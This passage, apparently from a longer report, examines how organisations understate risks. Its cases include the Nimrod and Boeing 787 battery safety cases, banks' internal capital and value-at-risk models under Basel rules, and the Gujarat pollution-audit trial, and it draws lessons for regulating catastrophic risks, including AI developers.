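Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the review called the safety case "archaeological", because people dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps. The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Engineers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, so when work on the safety case began in 2001, the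 Nimrod had been flying with all of these for only about 12 years. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

This is a nearly pure case of compliance theatre, although BAE's concealment went beyond that. It is also a case of complacency. People already believed the aircraft was safe, so they did the safety case badly, and the finished document gave them another reason to believe it. Meanwhile, the ministry's logistics organisation was under heavy pressure to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Managers could measure savings much more easily than airworthiness, and effort went into savings, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

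Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. That is plausible, but hindsight makes it easier to believe. He recommended that the ministry keep using safety cases, but write them itself, make them shorter and call them "Risk Cases". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists the faults he found in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's other safety cases, including great length, obscure language and consultants who might never have seen the aircraft.

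The British military's current manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, calls for independent assurance by someone free of commercial pressure and pressure from peers or superiors, but lets the managers of each safety case choose that person. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, but that independence was of little use because the adviser didn't read the reports.

### One in ten million for a battery

Boeing's 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. On 7 January 2013, one of them caught fire in an aircraft parked at Boston. Nine days later, the battery in the other position failed on another 787 during a flight in Japan, and the aircraft made an emergency landing. American regulators then grounded all US-registered 787s.

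The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced Boeing's certification figures in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Boeing had classed the release of smoke and fire from a battery as a catastrophic hazard, limited to once in a billion flight hours, and smoke without fire as a lesser hazard, limited to once in 10 million. It estimated that a cell would vent (burst its seal and release gas) about once in 10 million flight hours.

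That estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells made by the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. The sample may well have been large enough. If each cell had run for two years, the rule from earlier (divide 3 by the number of trials) would put the failure rate for a battery of eight cells below about 1 in 10 million per hour, at 95% confidence. But that rate applies to the aircraft battery only if aircraft cells and industrial cells are equally likely to fail. GS Yuasa argued that failure rates depended mainly on how it built the cells, and the aircraft cells had no service record yet. Its analysis didn't compare how customers used the two kinds of cell or what conditions the cells ran in.

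By the time of the two failures, the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. That is a rate of about one venting per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more ventings in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. Two events are too few to give the true rate, but even the lowest rate reasonably compatible with them, about one per 215,000 hours, is more than 40 times Boeing's estimate.

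The estimate equaled Boeing's limit for smoke, as it would if someone had worked backwards from the requirement. The match isn't proof that anyone did, and the choice of cells could be an innocent explanation for the error.

Boeing made a worse mistake about fire. It had concluded that only overcharging could make a battery burn, so it designed protections to keep the chance of an overcharge below one in a billion. It knew that a cell could short-circuit internally, but assumed that only that cell would vent and that the heat would not spread. This assumption relied heavily on a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a prototype battery and the neighbouring cells did not vent. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for someone with no prior knowledge, one success in one attempt implies a 1 in 3 chance of failure next time.

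Investigators repeated the nail test after the fires:

| Who ran the test | Temperature | Battery case grounded, as on the aircraft? | Did the overheating spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Typical of the battery's bay in flight (50–59°F) | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 86°F | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 86°F | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 158°F | Yes | Yes |
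| NTSB and a testing laboratory | 158°F, the battery's maximum | No | Yes |

There was only one test in each condition, so the evidence is thin, but GS Yuasa seems to have tested the battery in about the most forgiving setup available. The work to make an overcharge a one-in-a-billion event did not protect against a fire that started another way. Ord and colleagues warn about this kind of flawed argument.

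GS Yuasa prepared the analysis, the French company Thales and then Boeing reviewed it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted it. Some of the Boeing engineers who checked the tests were acting on the FAA's behalf. Each reviewer started from the previous one's assumption, so the extra reviews added less protection than one would expect from their number. The NTSB wanted companies to validate an assumption more rigorously when an error in it would be more dangerous.

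The repair relied much less on a low probability of battery failure. Boeing insulated the cells from each other, put the battery in a steel enclosure and added a duct to carry smoke outside. In January 2014 a technician at Narita airport noticed white smoke under another 787, according to the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014). Smoke should come out there if the new duct is working.

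The 787 figure was easier to test than the Nimrod's "improbable" because Boeing had stated a rate, and 52,000 hours of flying were enough to show that the rate was badly wrong.

### Evidence that doesn't start with an accident

Inquiries follow failures, so they can't show how many accidents safety cases have prevented. If a safety case leads an engineer to move a fuel pipe and the aircraft then flies without incident for 30 years, nobody investigates why. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* describes safety cases as accepted best practice in Britain's safety-critical industries, and suggests that they promote structured thinking and make hidden assumptions explicit. These are reasonable hopes, but wide acceptance doesn't show how much safety cases help. To measure that, someone would have to pick safety cases at random and check whether each had changed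 anything.

Regulators' ordinary files partly avoid this problem, since inspectors read risk assessments from sites where nothing has gone wrong. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* (2003), by the British regulator's laboratory, contrasts good assessments with bad ones in 26 case studies. One pitfall is carrying out an assessment to justify a decision the company has already made. Another is "salami slicing", where a company divides a dangerous job among several workers so that each one's individual risk looks acceptable, although the total number of expected injuries is the same. The laboratory chose its examples to illustrate mistakes, so they don't show how common gaming is either, but they do show that it happens in routine work as well as before disasters.

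One pitfall is "reverse ALARP", in which a company uses an ALARP calculation to justify removing a safeguard it already has, rather than to decide whether to add one. Suppose a gas alarm costs £20,000 a year to maintain, and the company uses a model to estimate that it prevents 0.001 deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, the alarm is worth £2,000 a year, a tenth of its cost, so the company proposes to switch it off.

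This has no obvious flaw. If an alarm isn't worth buying, it doesn't seem worth keeping either, and the £20,000 might save more lives elsewhere. Under a strict ban, companies would also add safeguards and never drop any, which is the ratchet that British reformers complain about.

The better objection is that the model is especially likely to have understated the value of the safeguards a company proposes to remove. A company will usually run the calculation only for safeguards it would like to lose, and will pursue the ones that come out as least useful. Systems with the lowest risk estimates tend to be riskier than they look for the same reason. If the model left out nine-tenths of the leaks that the alarm would catch, the alarm was worth its cost. HSE tells its inspectors in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* that relaxing control measures "will be exceptional". Its examples are new evidence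 that a substance is much less toxic than people thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. Both involve new evidence or changed circumstances, rather than just a new calculation by the company.

### Norway's argument about acceptance criteria

Norway has probably had the most direct debate on whether fixed limits help. Oil companies there had used "risk acceptance criteria", upper limits on acceptable risk, for more than 20 years when *On the use of risk acceptance criteria* (Aven and Vinnem, 2005) proposed doing without them. Most people in the industry thought a risk analysis was meaningless without a criterion to compare it with. ALARP also applied, but the criteria had a more active role than in Britain.

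Aven and Vinnem object that a risk criterion shifts attention from improving safety to meeting the criterion. Once the calculated risk is low enough, an engineer may never ask whether a better layout would make the platform safer for little extra money. They propose that companies instead compare the costs and benefits, broadly defined, of different options, with no risk limit set in advance. They describe this approach as closer to British ALARP, but not a direct copy.

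This argument rests on experience of the industry rather than measurement, and would be more persuasive with evidence that platforms designed without criteria turned out safer. Their approach is also as vulnerable as ALARP to an understated risk estimate.

Norwegian regulations required each operator to write its own risk acceptance criteria. The reasoning was that an operator fully responsible for finding and controlling its hazards should also set its own limits. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, use expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, to argue that this is a mistake. A company's criteria will reflect its own losses, which generally differ from society's.

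For example, suppose a blowout would cost society £1 billion, of which the operator would pay £200 million. A valve that lowers the yearly chance of a blowout by 1 in 1,000 is worth £1 million a year to society but only £200,000 to the operator. If the valve costs £500,000 a year, a self-interested operator will write a criterion that it can meet without the valve, and it can do so without distorting any estimate. The operator may know its platform better than any official, but that knowledge helps with estimating the risk, not with deciding how much of it other people should bear. The same applies to AI developers that set their own thresholds.

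Abrahamsen and Aven conclude that if there are to be criteria, the authorities should write them. Aven could therefore consistently believe that it is best to have no criteria and worst to have them written by the people they constrain.

### Why keep a fixed limit at all

The strongest reason for risk limits is fairness to neighbours. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* justifies such limits partly on the principle that other people's activities should not significantly raise the risks of a person's daily life without that person's consent.

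Weighing costs against benefits can leave a few people facing a high risk. Suppose only three people live near a plant, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of being killed by it, and removing the danger would cost £100,000 a year. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 a year, worth £6,000 at £2 million each. The cost is about 17 times the benefit, so the company leaves the danger in place. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on each person's annual risk would force it to reduce the danger or buy the neighbours' houses. A broader cost-benefit analysis could count the unfairness too, but somebody would have to decide what it is worth each time, usually with the company arguing for a low figure.

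Dropping the numbers also causes problems. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency compared seven EU countries and found large differences in criteria and methods, with Germany not assessing frequencies at all. Where regulators use reference accidents instead of probabilities, the agency found that the worst accidents generally go unassessed, partly because terms such as "worst conceivable" and "worst credible" are poorly defined. Companies can still game this approach by arguing that an inconvenient accident isn't credible.

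### One model for everyone

The Netherlands prescribes a single program, SAFETI-NL, for calculating the risk around hazardous sites, so companies can't choose a model because it gives them a favourable result. The accompanying manual fixes many of the inputs, including which accidents to consider and what failure rates to use for standard equipment.

With one compulsory model, a company can't run five and report the lowest result. An inspector can rerun the calculation, and a town can compare two sites knowing that any difference comes from the sites, not the consultants. In the ammonia store exercise, the teams' estimates came much closer together once they shared assumptions, which suggests that a compulsory model could remove much of the variation between consultants.

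But the teams' estimates got closer because the teams agreed with each other, and people can agree on something false. If a rule had made them all use one failure rate for the arm that unloads trucks, their huge disagreement about it would have disappeared without anyone learning how often such arms fail. A reader of the official result would see one figure and no sign of the dispute. If the prescribed model understates the risk from a type of accident by a factor of ten, it does so at every site in the country, and homes that appear to face a risk of 1 in a million a year really face 1 in 100,000.

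A fixed failure rate also assigns the same figure to a company that inspects its pipes every week and one that neglects them. A company can therefore lower its calculated risk by moving a tank further from the fence, but not by improving maintenance. It can still game the inputs it supplies, such as how much it stores or how quickly its staff would close a valve.

A shared error is easy to correct, because officials can change one number and recalculate every site. But they may be reluctant to do so if the new number would put hundreds of existing homes over the limit. One partial remedy is to keep the prescribed model for permits, but pay independent teams to assess a sample of sites with other models and publish how much the results differ.

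## Banks that calculate their own risk

The Dutch government makes every hazardous site use the same risk model, but bank regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold. Basel II, the international agreement that allowed this, took effect in Germany in 2007. Banking offers unusually good field evidence on gaming because borrowers default and traders lose money often enough for researchers to check the banks' estimates against what happened.

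### How a lower estimate saves capital

Capital here means money from a bank's shareholders, not its depositors or lenders. It absorbs losses, so a bank with more capital is less likely to fail. But governments protect depositors and sometimes rescue failing banks, which tempts bankers to use little capital and leave other people with the losses. Regulators therefore require a minimum level of capital.

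The first Basel agreement, in 1988, gave each broad group of loans a fixed risk weight, the percentage of a loan that counts towards the capital requirement. Company loans had a weight of 100%, and banks needed capital equal to 8% of their weighted loans, so a €100 million company loan required €8 million of capital. A loan to a risky company required the same capital as a loan to a safe one but earned more interest, so banks could exploit the rule even though it didn't use their own risk estimates. Critics soon complained that it rewarded risky lending.

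Basel II made the weight depend on the borrower. A bank with an approved model estimates each company's probability of default, the chance that it will fail to meet its debts within a year, and a standard formula converts this into a risk weight. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives figures for the median loan in its German data, which had a reported probability of default of 0.38%. The formula gives a weight of 65%, so an unsecured loan of €100 million requires €5.19 million of capital. If the bank had reported 0.49%, the weight would have been 73% and the requirement €5.85 million, or €660,000 more for the same loan.

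### One company, two estimates

Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 chose to use their own models. They couldn't switch all their loans at once, because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio, which could take years. The banks also reported default probabilities for the portfolios still awaiting approval, but those figures didn't affect how much capital the banks needed.

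A company might therefore borrow from two banks, only one of which could lower its capital requirement by reporting a low probability of default. Both banks were estimating the same probability, because it describes the company and not the loan. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. At the median, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

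That comparison doesn't show which bank was right, but the later defaults do:

| Year | Estimate affected capital: reported probability of default | Actual default rate | Estimate did not affect capital: reported probability of default | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
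| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

Risk estimates that affected the banks' capital were too low every year, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Estimates that didn't affect capital were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards. The recession is a poor explanation for the low estimates, because the same banks made both sets and the shortfall continued through the recovery.

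An early version of the paper (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The abstract of the published article (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) no longer gives this range, and the yearly figures suggest it was too narrow.

### What the banks charged

The best evidence that the banks knew the real risk is the interest they charged. A lender who believes a borrower is unusually safe will normally accept a lower rate, since a competitor would. But the banks charged 8.8% on average when their estimates affected how much capital they had to hold, and 7.9% when they didn't. Even for the same company in the same year, the rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher on the loans with the lower reported risk. This pricing suggests that the people setting interest rates knew about risks that the reported figures left out.

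This evidence has limits. The German credit register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayments and company accounts. The same-company comparison has only 1,677 observations for interest rates, against 50,798 for default probabilities. A bank with few competitors can also charge higher rates whatever the risk. Banks couldn't easily change an approved model, while a loan officer could raise the rate as soon as bad news arrived. Somebody at the bank may therefore have known the true risk without anyone deciding to mislead the supervisor.

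### Larger errors where they saved more

If the errors were innocent, they shouldn't depend on how much a bank gained from them. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital when the borrower already looks very safe, and that is where the reported figures were furthest from the truth:

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate, compared with the report | Capital per €100 lent, using the report | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults | Extra capital for all such loans |
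|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 | €24.4 billion |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 | €1.2 billion |

In total, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

However, the table exaggerates how much of this was gaming, because it sorts loans by the estimates, and the lowest estimates tend to be too low even when banks are honest. Behn and colleagues ran a fairer test. They sorted companies by their average estimate across banks, then compared different banks' estimates for the same company. Estimates that affected capital were lower than those that didn't, by about 30% for the safer half of companies and about 12% for the riskier half. The pattern is weaker than in the table, but chance errors don't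 easily explain it.

Banks that were short of capital also reported lower probabilities of default than other banks did for the same company. Regulators measure a bank's capital against its risk-weighted loans, so a bank that understates its risk appears to have more capital. This makes the finding more striking, because the low estimates would have made these banks look less short of capital than they were. The best-capitalised banks' estimates were too high on average.

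When a portfolio moved to the new rules, the estimates for existing borrowers hardly changed, so the banks don't seem to have doctored old figures. But the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform underpredicted defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before it. There was no clear difference of this kind among loans still waiting to switch. Behn and colleagues, who do not accuse the banks of fraud, point out that some model inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, depend on judgment. They add that banks have less reason to record bad news when it raises their capital requirement, which is how Goodhart's law would work in a bank.

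### Innocent explanations

The default rates show that the approved models gave nearly all borrowers too low a probability of default, so the new risk estimates were not lower simply because many loans were safer than people had thought. The models were somewhat better at telling which companies would default, but a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of nearly all of them.

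The banks might also have first switched the portfolios with the most optimistic risk estimates. They had limited room to do so, because supervisors approved models partly on how well they performed, and nearly every portfolio had to switch within about five years. The order of switching also wouldn't explain why the errors were worse for new loans.

It's harder to dismiss the possibility that banks attracted the customers whose risk they had underestimated. Suppose five banks honestly assess the same company. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can make the best offer and win the business. Its estimate goes on record, so recorded estimates end up too low without any dishonesty. This would explain why new loans were the problem, but not why the interest rates were higher, since a bank that won customers this way should have charged them less. The shortfall probably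 came partly from this effect and partly from deliberate choices. In both cases, the banks had less capital to absorb losses than regulators intended.

Supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, so they had few defaults to judge each one by, and they couldn't see the interest rates. Still, banks seem to have been more careful when someone could catch them. They didn't change their estimates for existing borrowers, where a sudden drop would have stood out. They also underreported less for companies with a public credit rating, which supervisors could use for comparison. But only 0.1% of the companies had one, so this is weak evidence that closer supervision would solve the problem.

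### Days when losses exceed the forecast

Banks also report the risk on the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. The usual measure is value-at-risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. A bank that reports a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than that on 1 trading day in 100, or about 2.5 days a year.

If a bank's risk figure is accurate, its losses should therefore exceed that figure equally often whether it takes large or small risks, and frequent breaches suggest that the figure is too low. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches at large American, European and Canadian institutions from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 per quarter, close to the expected 0.63. But it was only 0.09 in 2002–2006, then 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and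 0.15 afterwards. The banks had overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the crisis, when regulators most needed to know it.

A crisis can surprise honest analysts too, so Begley and colleagues controlled for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks. When a bank began a quarter with equity (shareholders' capital) one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches that quarter, over twice the average. The link between low equity and breaches was stronger for banks with large trading businesses, after a bank's shares had done badly, and when the financial system was under stress. In each case, the bank had more to gain from a lower capital requirement or would have found it harder to raise capital.

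An innocent explanation is still possible, because a bank that misjudged the crisis would both lose equity and have more breaches. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the penalty rules. Regulators count a bank's breaches over the past year, and from the fifth one the bank faces a higher capital requirement, more scrutiny and extra compliance costs. A bank with four breaches therefore has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has less reason to avoid another because it already faces many of these consequences.

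Banks just over the five-breach threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. A bank's model is unlikely to get much worse between the fourth breach and the fifth, so the jump suggests that incentives matter. The evidence isn't conclusive, because breaches tend to cluster and a bank that has just had its fifth may still be in the middle of a bad month. But low equity still predicted more breaches after the researchers controlled for earlier ones.

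### Choosing a lenient model

Banks have many legitimate ways to get a lower value-at-risk. An analyst can estimate tomorrow's possible losses by replaying the market movements of the past year, or of the past four years. If the past year was calm and there was a crash two years ago, the one-year version will give a much lower figure, and the bank can defend either choice. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the amount of past data and the length of time over which the bank measured losses. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a more lenient simulation method reported less market risk than other banks but actually had more.

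These findings are close to the theoretical case of a company that runs five defensible models and reports the lowest result. They don't show that any particular bank tried several methods and picked one because of its result. Showing that would require records from inside the bank.

By January 2012, traders in the investment office of the American bank JPMorgan had built up huge bets on companies' creditworthiness, and that month the office's growing risk pushed the whole bank over its own value-at-risk limit. According to the US Senate subcommittee that investigated, the office adopted a new model at the end of the month, and its reported value-at-risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The bank was back under its limit without having sold anything, and the traders then enlarged their bets. Begley and colleagues put the bank's loss at about $6.2 billion.

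The staff argued, reasonably, that the old model overstated the risk. But the bank's own review later found a spreadsheet error in the new one. A formula meant to divide by the average of two numbers divided by their sum instead, so markets looked about half as volatile as they should have. The error was probably accidental, but people who wanted a lower figure and got one had little reason to look for it. The bank went back to the old model in May.

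### Penalties and floors

Regulators use backtesting, which compares past forecasts with actual results, to penalize banks that understate their risk. Under the rules that Begley and colleagues studied, a bank's capital requirement for trading is its ten-day value-at-risk times a multiplier of at least 3. The multiplier starts to rise at the fifth breach in a year and reaches 4 at the tenth.

Suppose a bank's honest estimate of its value-at-risk is $100 million, which requires $300 million of capital. If it reports $75 million instead, it needs only $225 million. If daily losses follow a bell curve, the bank will then have about ten breaches a year instead of 2.5, and its multiplier will rise from 3 to 4. Its requirement becomes 4 × $75 million, or $300 million, the same as if it had reported honestly. The highest multiplier therefore removes the future saving without penalizing the bank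 for its earlier underreporting. A bank that is desperate for capital this year may find that a very good deal, though the extra scrutiny makes it less attractive.

Backtesting catches large understatements of risk more reliably than small ones. On the same assumptions, a bank that understates its risk by a quarter has about a 97% chance of at least five breaches in a year, while a bank that understates it by a tenth has about an even chance of four or fewer. About 11% of banks that state their risk accurately would also have at least five breaches by chance, so regulators can't make the test much stricter without penalising many of them.

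Supervisors can also demand extra capital from a bank whose models they distrust, or inspect the models on site. The European Central Bank began a review in 2017 that involved more than 200 inspections and about 100 staff, according to Behn and colleagues.

Floors limit how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, even if nobody detects it. Under a 2017 revision of the Basel rules, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and it gains nothing by reducing its estimates further. But it also has nothing to gain from making its loans safer unless the standard weights fall too, which brings back some of the problem that Basel II was meant to solve.

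The 2017 rules also set a minimum for the estimates themselves, 0.05% for a company's probability of default. In the German data, the loans with the lowest estimates had an average reported probability of 0.06% and an actual default rate of 0.53%. The minimum would therefore have done little to raise the estimates for these loans, which accounted for most of the missing capital.

The European Union is phasing in the floor on total results, which is 55% in 2026 and due to reach 72.5% in 2030. The United States is moving further away from banks' own models. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains that the largest American banks must currently calculate their capital both with standard weights and with their own models, then use the more demanding result. In March 2026 regulators proposed a single method instead. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital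 Framework* reports that the proposal would end the use of banks' models for credit risk and for operational risk (such as fraud or computer failures).

The proposal would still let banks use models for trading risk, but according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), they would need supervisors' approval and would have to show that the models were sound for each trading desk. The proposal leaves out the international floor on those models' results. The Federal Reserve (2026) maintains that banks would keep their capacity to absorb losses. Its head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

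If the rules pass in this form, American regulators will stop using banks' own estimates for loans, where the German study found underreporting. They will still use them for trading, where Begley and colleagues also found underreporting, and will depend on model approval and backtesting to prevent it.

### From bank losses to rare catastrophes

The bank studies show that sophisticated, closely supervised organisations report lower risks when they gain from doing so, and that they can do it through many small, defensible choices. This can happen even when losses are rare, so a company estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe could do the same. It might even have more freedom, because it would have less data to constrain its choices.

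The German loans produced roughly 6,200 defaults over five years, when the banks' estimates implied about 4,200. An error of that proportion would be far harder to detect in an estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose a company claims that its system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the true chance is 1.5 times that. Regulators would need more than 100,000 years of operation, added up across all such systems, to have a 50% chance of noticing the error from the record. By then there would have been more than 15 catastrophes.

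Backtesting doesn't work well for rare disasters, even inside a bank. Consider a trade that earns $1 million on 199 days out of 200 and loses $500 million on the remaining day. It loses money on only 0.5% of days, so its value-at-risk at the 99% level is zero. Its losses would exceed that figure about once a year and almost never five times, so the bank would pass the test while losing money on average.

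Penalties after the event also work only if the company survives and can pay, which a regulator can't count on after a catastrophe. Floors are easier to apply outside banking, because a regulator can reject any estimate below a set level without knowing the true risk. The regulator still has to choose that level, and the German loans show that a floor achieves little when it's set near the figures companies already report.

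Interest rates gave researchers a useful second sign of what the banks believed, because understating the risk when setting them would have cost the banks money. Insurance premiums may offer a similar sign for rarer harms. If a company tells its regulator that an accident is nearly impossible but pays a high premium to insure against it, the regulator has good reason to ask why.

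## Experiments on misreporting, near misses and precise numbers

Experiments avoid many of the innocent explanations that complicate the bank data. Of the three charges, they give the most support to gaming, mainly because of a large trial with real factories in India. The experiments on complacency mostly test how people react to a near miss, not to being told that a risk is acceptable. The evidence on false precision is mixed, and some of it favours using numbers.

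### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The rules included safeguards. For example, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification over an inaccurate report. But the regulator thought the audits too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them.

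Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate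 quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. To find out how wrong the reports were, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the old-system plants near the end of the second year.

About 56% of the colleges' readings at those plants were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% within them. The auditors had therefore falsely reported 29% of all readings as compliant. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were.

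Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the particulate limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range, so the auditors' figure can't be explained by plants cleaning up just enough to pass. Many of the other plants were well over the limit, and some were far below it. Auditors seem to have reported even some very clean plants as barely compliant, presumably because writing down a plausible figure was cheaper than measuring.

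The auditors did more than round down borderline cases. Under the old system, many plants could pass even though they were so far over the limit that a decent audit should have caught them. The limit for one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater is 30 milligrams per litre, but the colleges' readings averaged 191 among plants whose wastewater received no further treatment.

### What changed when the plant stopped choosing the auditor

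The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

The trial gives unusually good evidence that incentives caused the misreporting, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. At plants under the reformed system, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit. The same firms told the truth more often when the plant didn't choose or pay them and someone might check their readings, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

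Actual pollution was also lower at the plants under the reformed system, by 0.21 standard deviations. A summary of the trial by Duflo and colleagues gives the reduction as 28%. The researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. They included plants that had never filed an audit, which mattered because about 30% of plants filed nothing in a typical year, and the dirtiest ones seem to have been especially likely not to file under the old system.

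Nearly all of this came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. That is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

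The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. It depends partly on a few plants under the old system that had extremely high readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the plants had a history of violations and also had high readings for other pollutants.

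A regulator who wants to copy only one part of the reform can't tell from the trial whether that part would work alone, because the trial had too few plants to test the parts separately. The parts probably depend on each other. Auditors who are paid more can still file false reports if nobody checks their work. Even with checks, auditors chosen by the plants still have a reason to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency brings in business.

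There is some suggestive evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but every plant in the reformed system started the bonus at once, so another change at the same time could explain the rise. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after a backcheck of one of their clients, apparently because they realised they might be checked there too.

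The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors and the colleges that check them may eventually learn to collude. Gujarat adopted the reform in January 2015.

### Can anyone backcheck a probability?

Somebody else can check the Gujarat auditors' emissions readings by measuring again the following week, but nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion by visiting a plant.

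A regulator could still use two parts of the reform for risk estimates, assigning analysts to companies at random and paying them from a common fund, because neither depends on what is being estimated. Backchecks and accuracy bonuses are harder to adapt. The closest equivalent to a backcheck is a second estimate by an independent team. In the ammonia store exercise, teams with no reason to cheat differed by a factor of up to 14,000, so one large disagreement proves very little about either team.

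A consistent bias would show up over many estimates. Suppose that honest estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, in either direction, as in the earlier examples. The gap between two honest estimates has a standard deviation of about 1.4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the average gap over n pairs has a standard deviation of 1.4 divided by the square root of n. If an analyst always understates the risk 10-fold, the regulator needs to compare about 8 of the analyst's estimates with second estimates to have an even chance of finding an average gap at least two standard deviations from zero. For a 3-fold understatement, it needs to compare about 35.

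A regulator that oversees hundreds of chemical plants could do that, but one that oversees a handful of companies, each producing a few risk estimates a year, might have to wait a long time. The companies and their methods would change in the meantime.

When the truth is unknown, a bonus for accuracy would reward an analyst for agreeing with the second team. The analyst would then have a reason to guess that team's answer. If both teams rely on the same flawed model, both will look accurate.

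The measurements that go into an estimate are easier to check. An inspector can count the failures in a company's maintenance log, rerun a sample of its tests or ask for the results it threw away. Similarly, an outsider with access to an AI developer's model could repeat the developer's measurement of how often the model answered dangerous questions. Such checks would keep the developer from skewing its data, though it could still skew its judgments.

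### Falling just short of a goal

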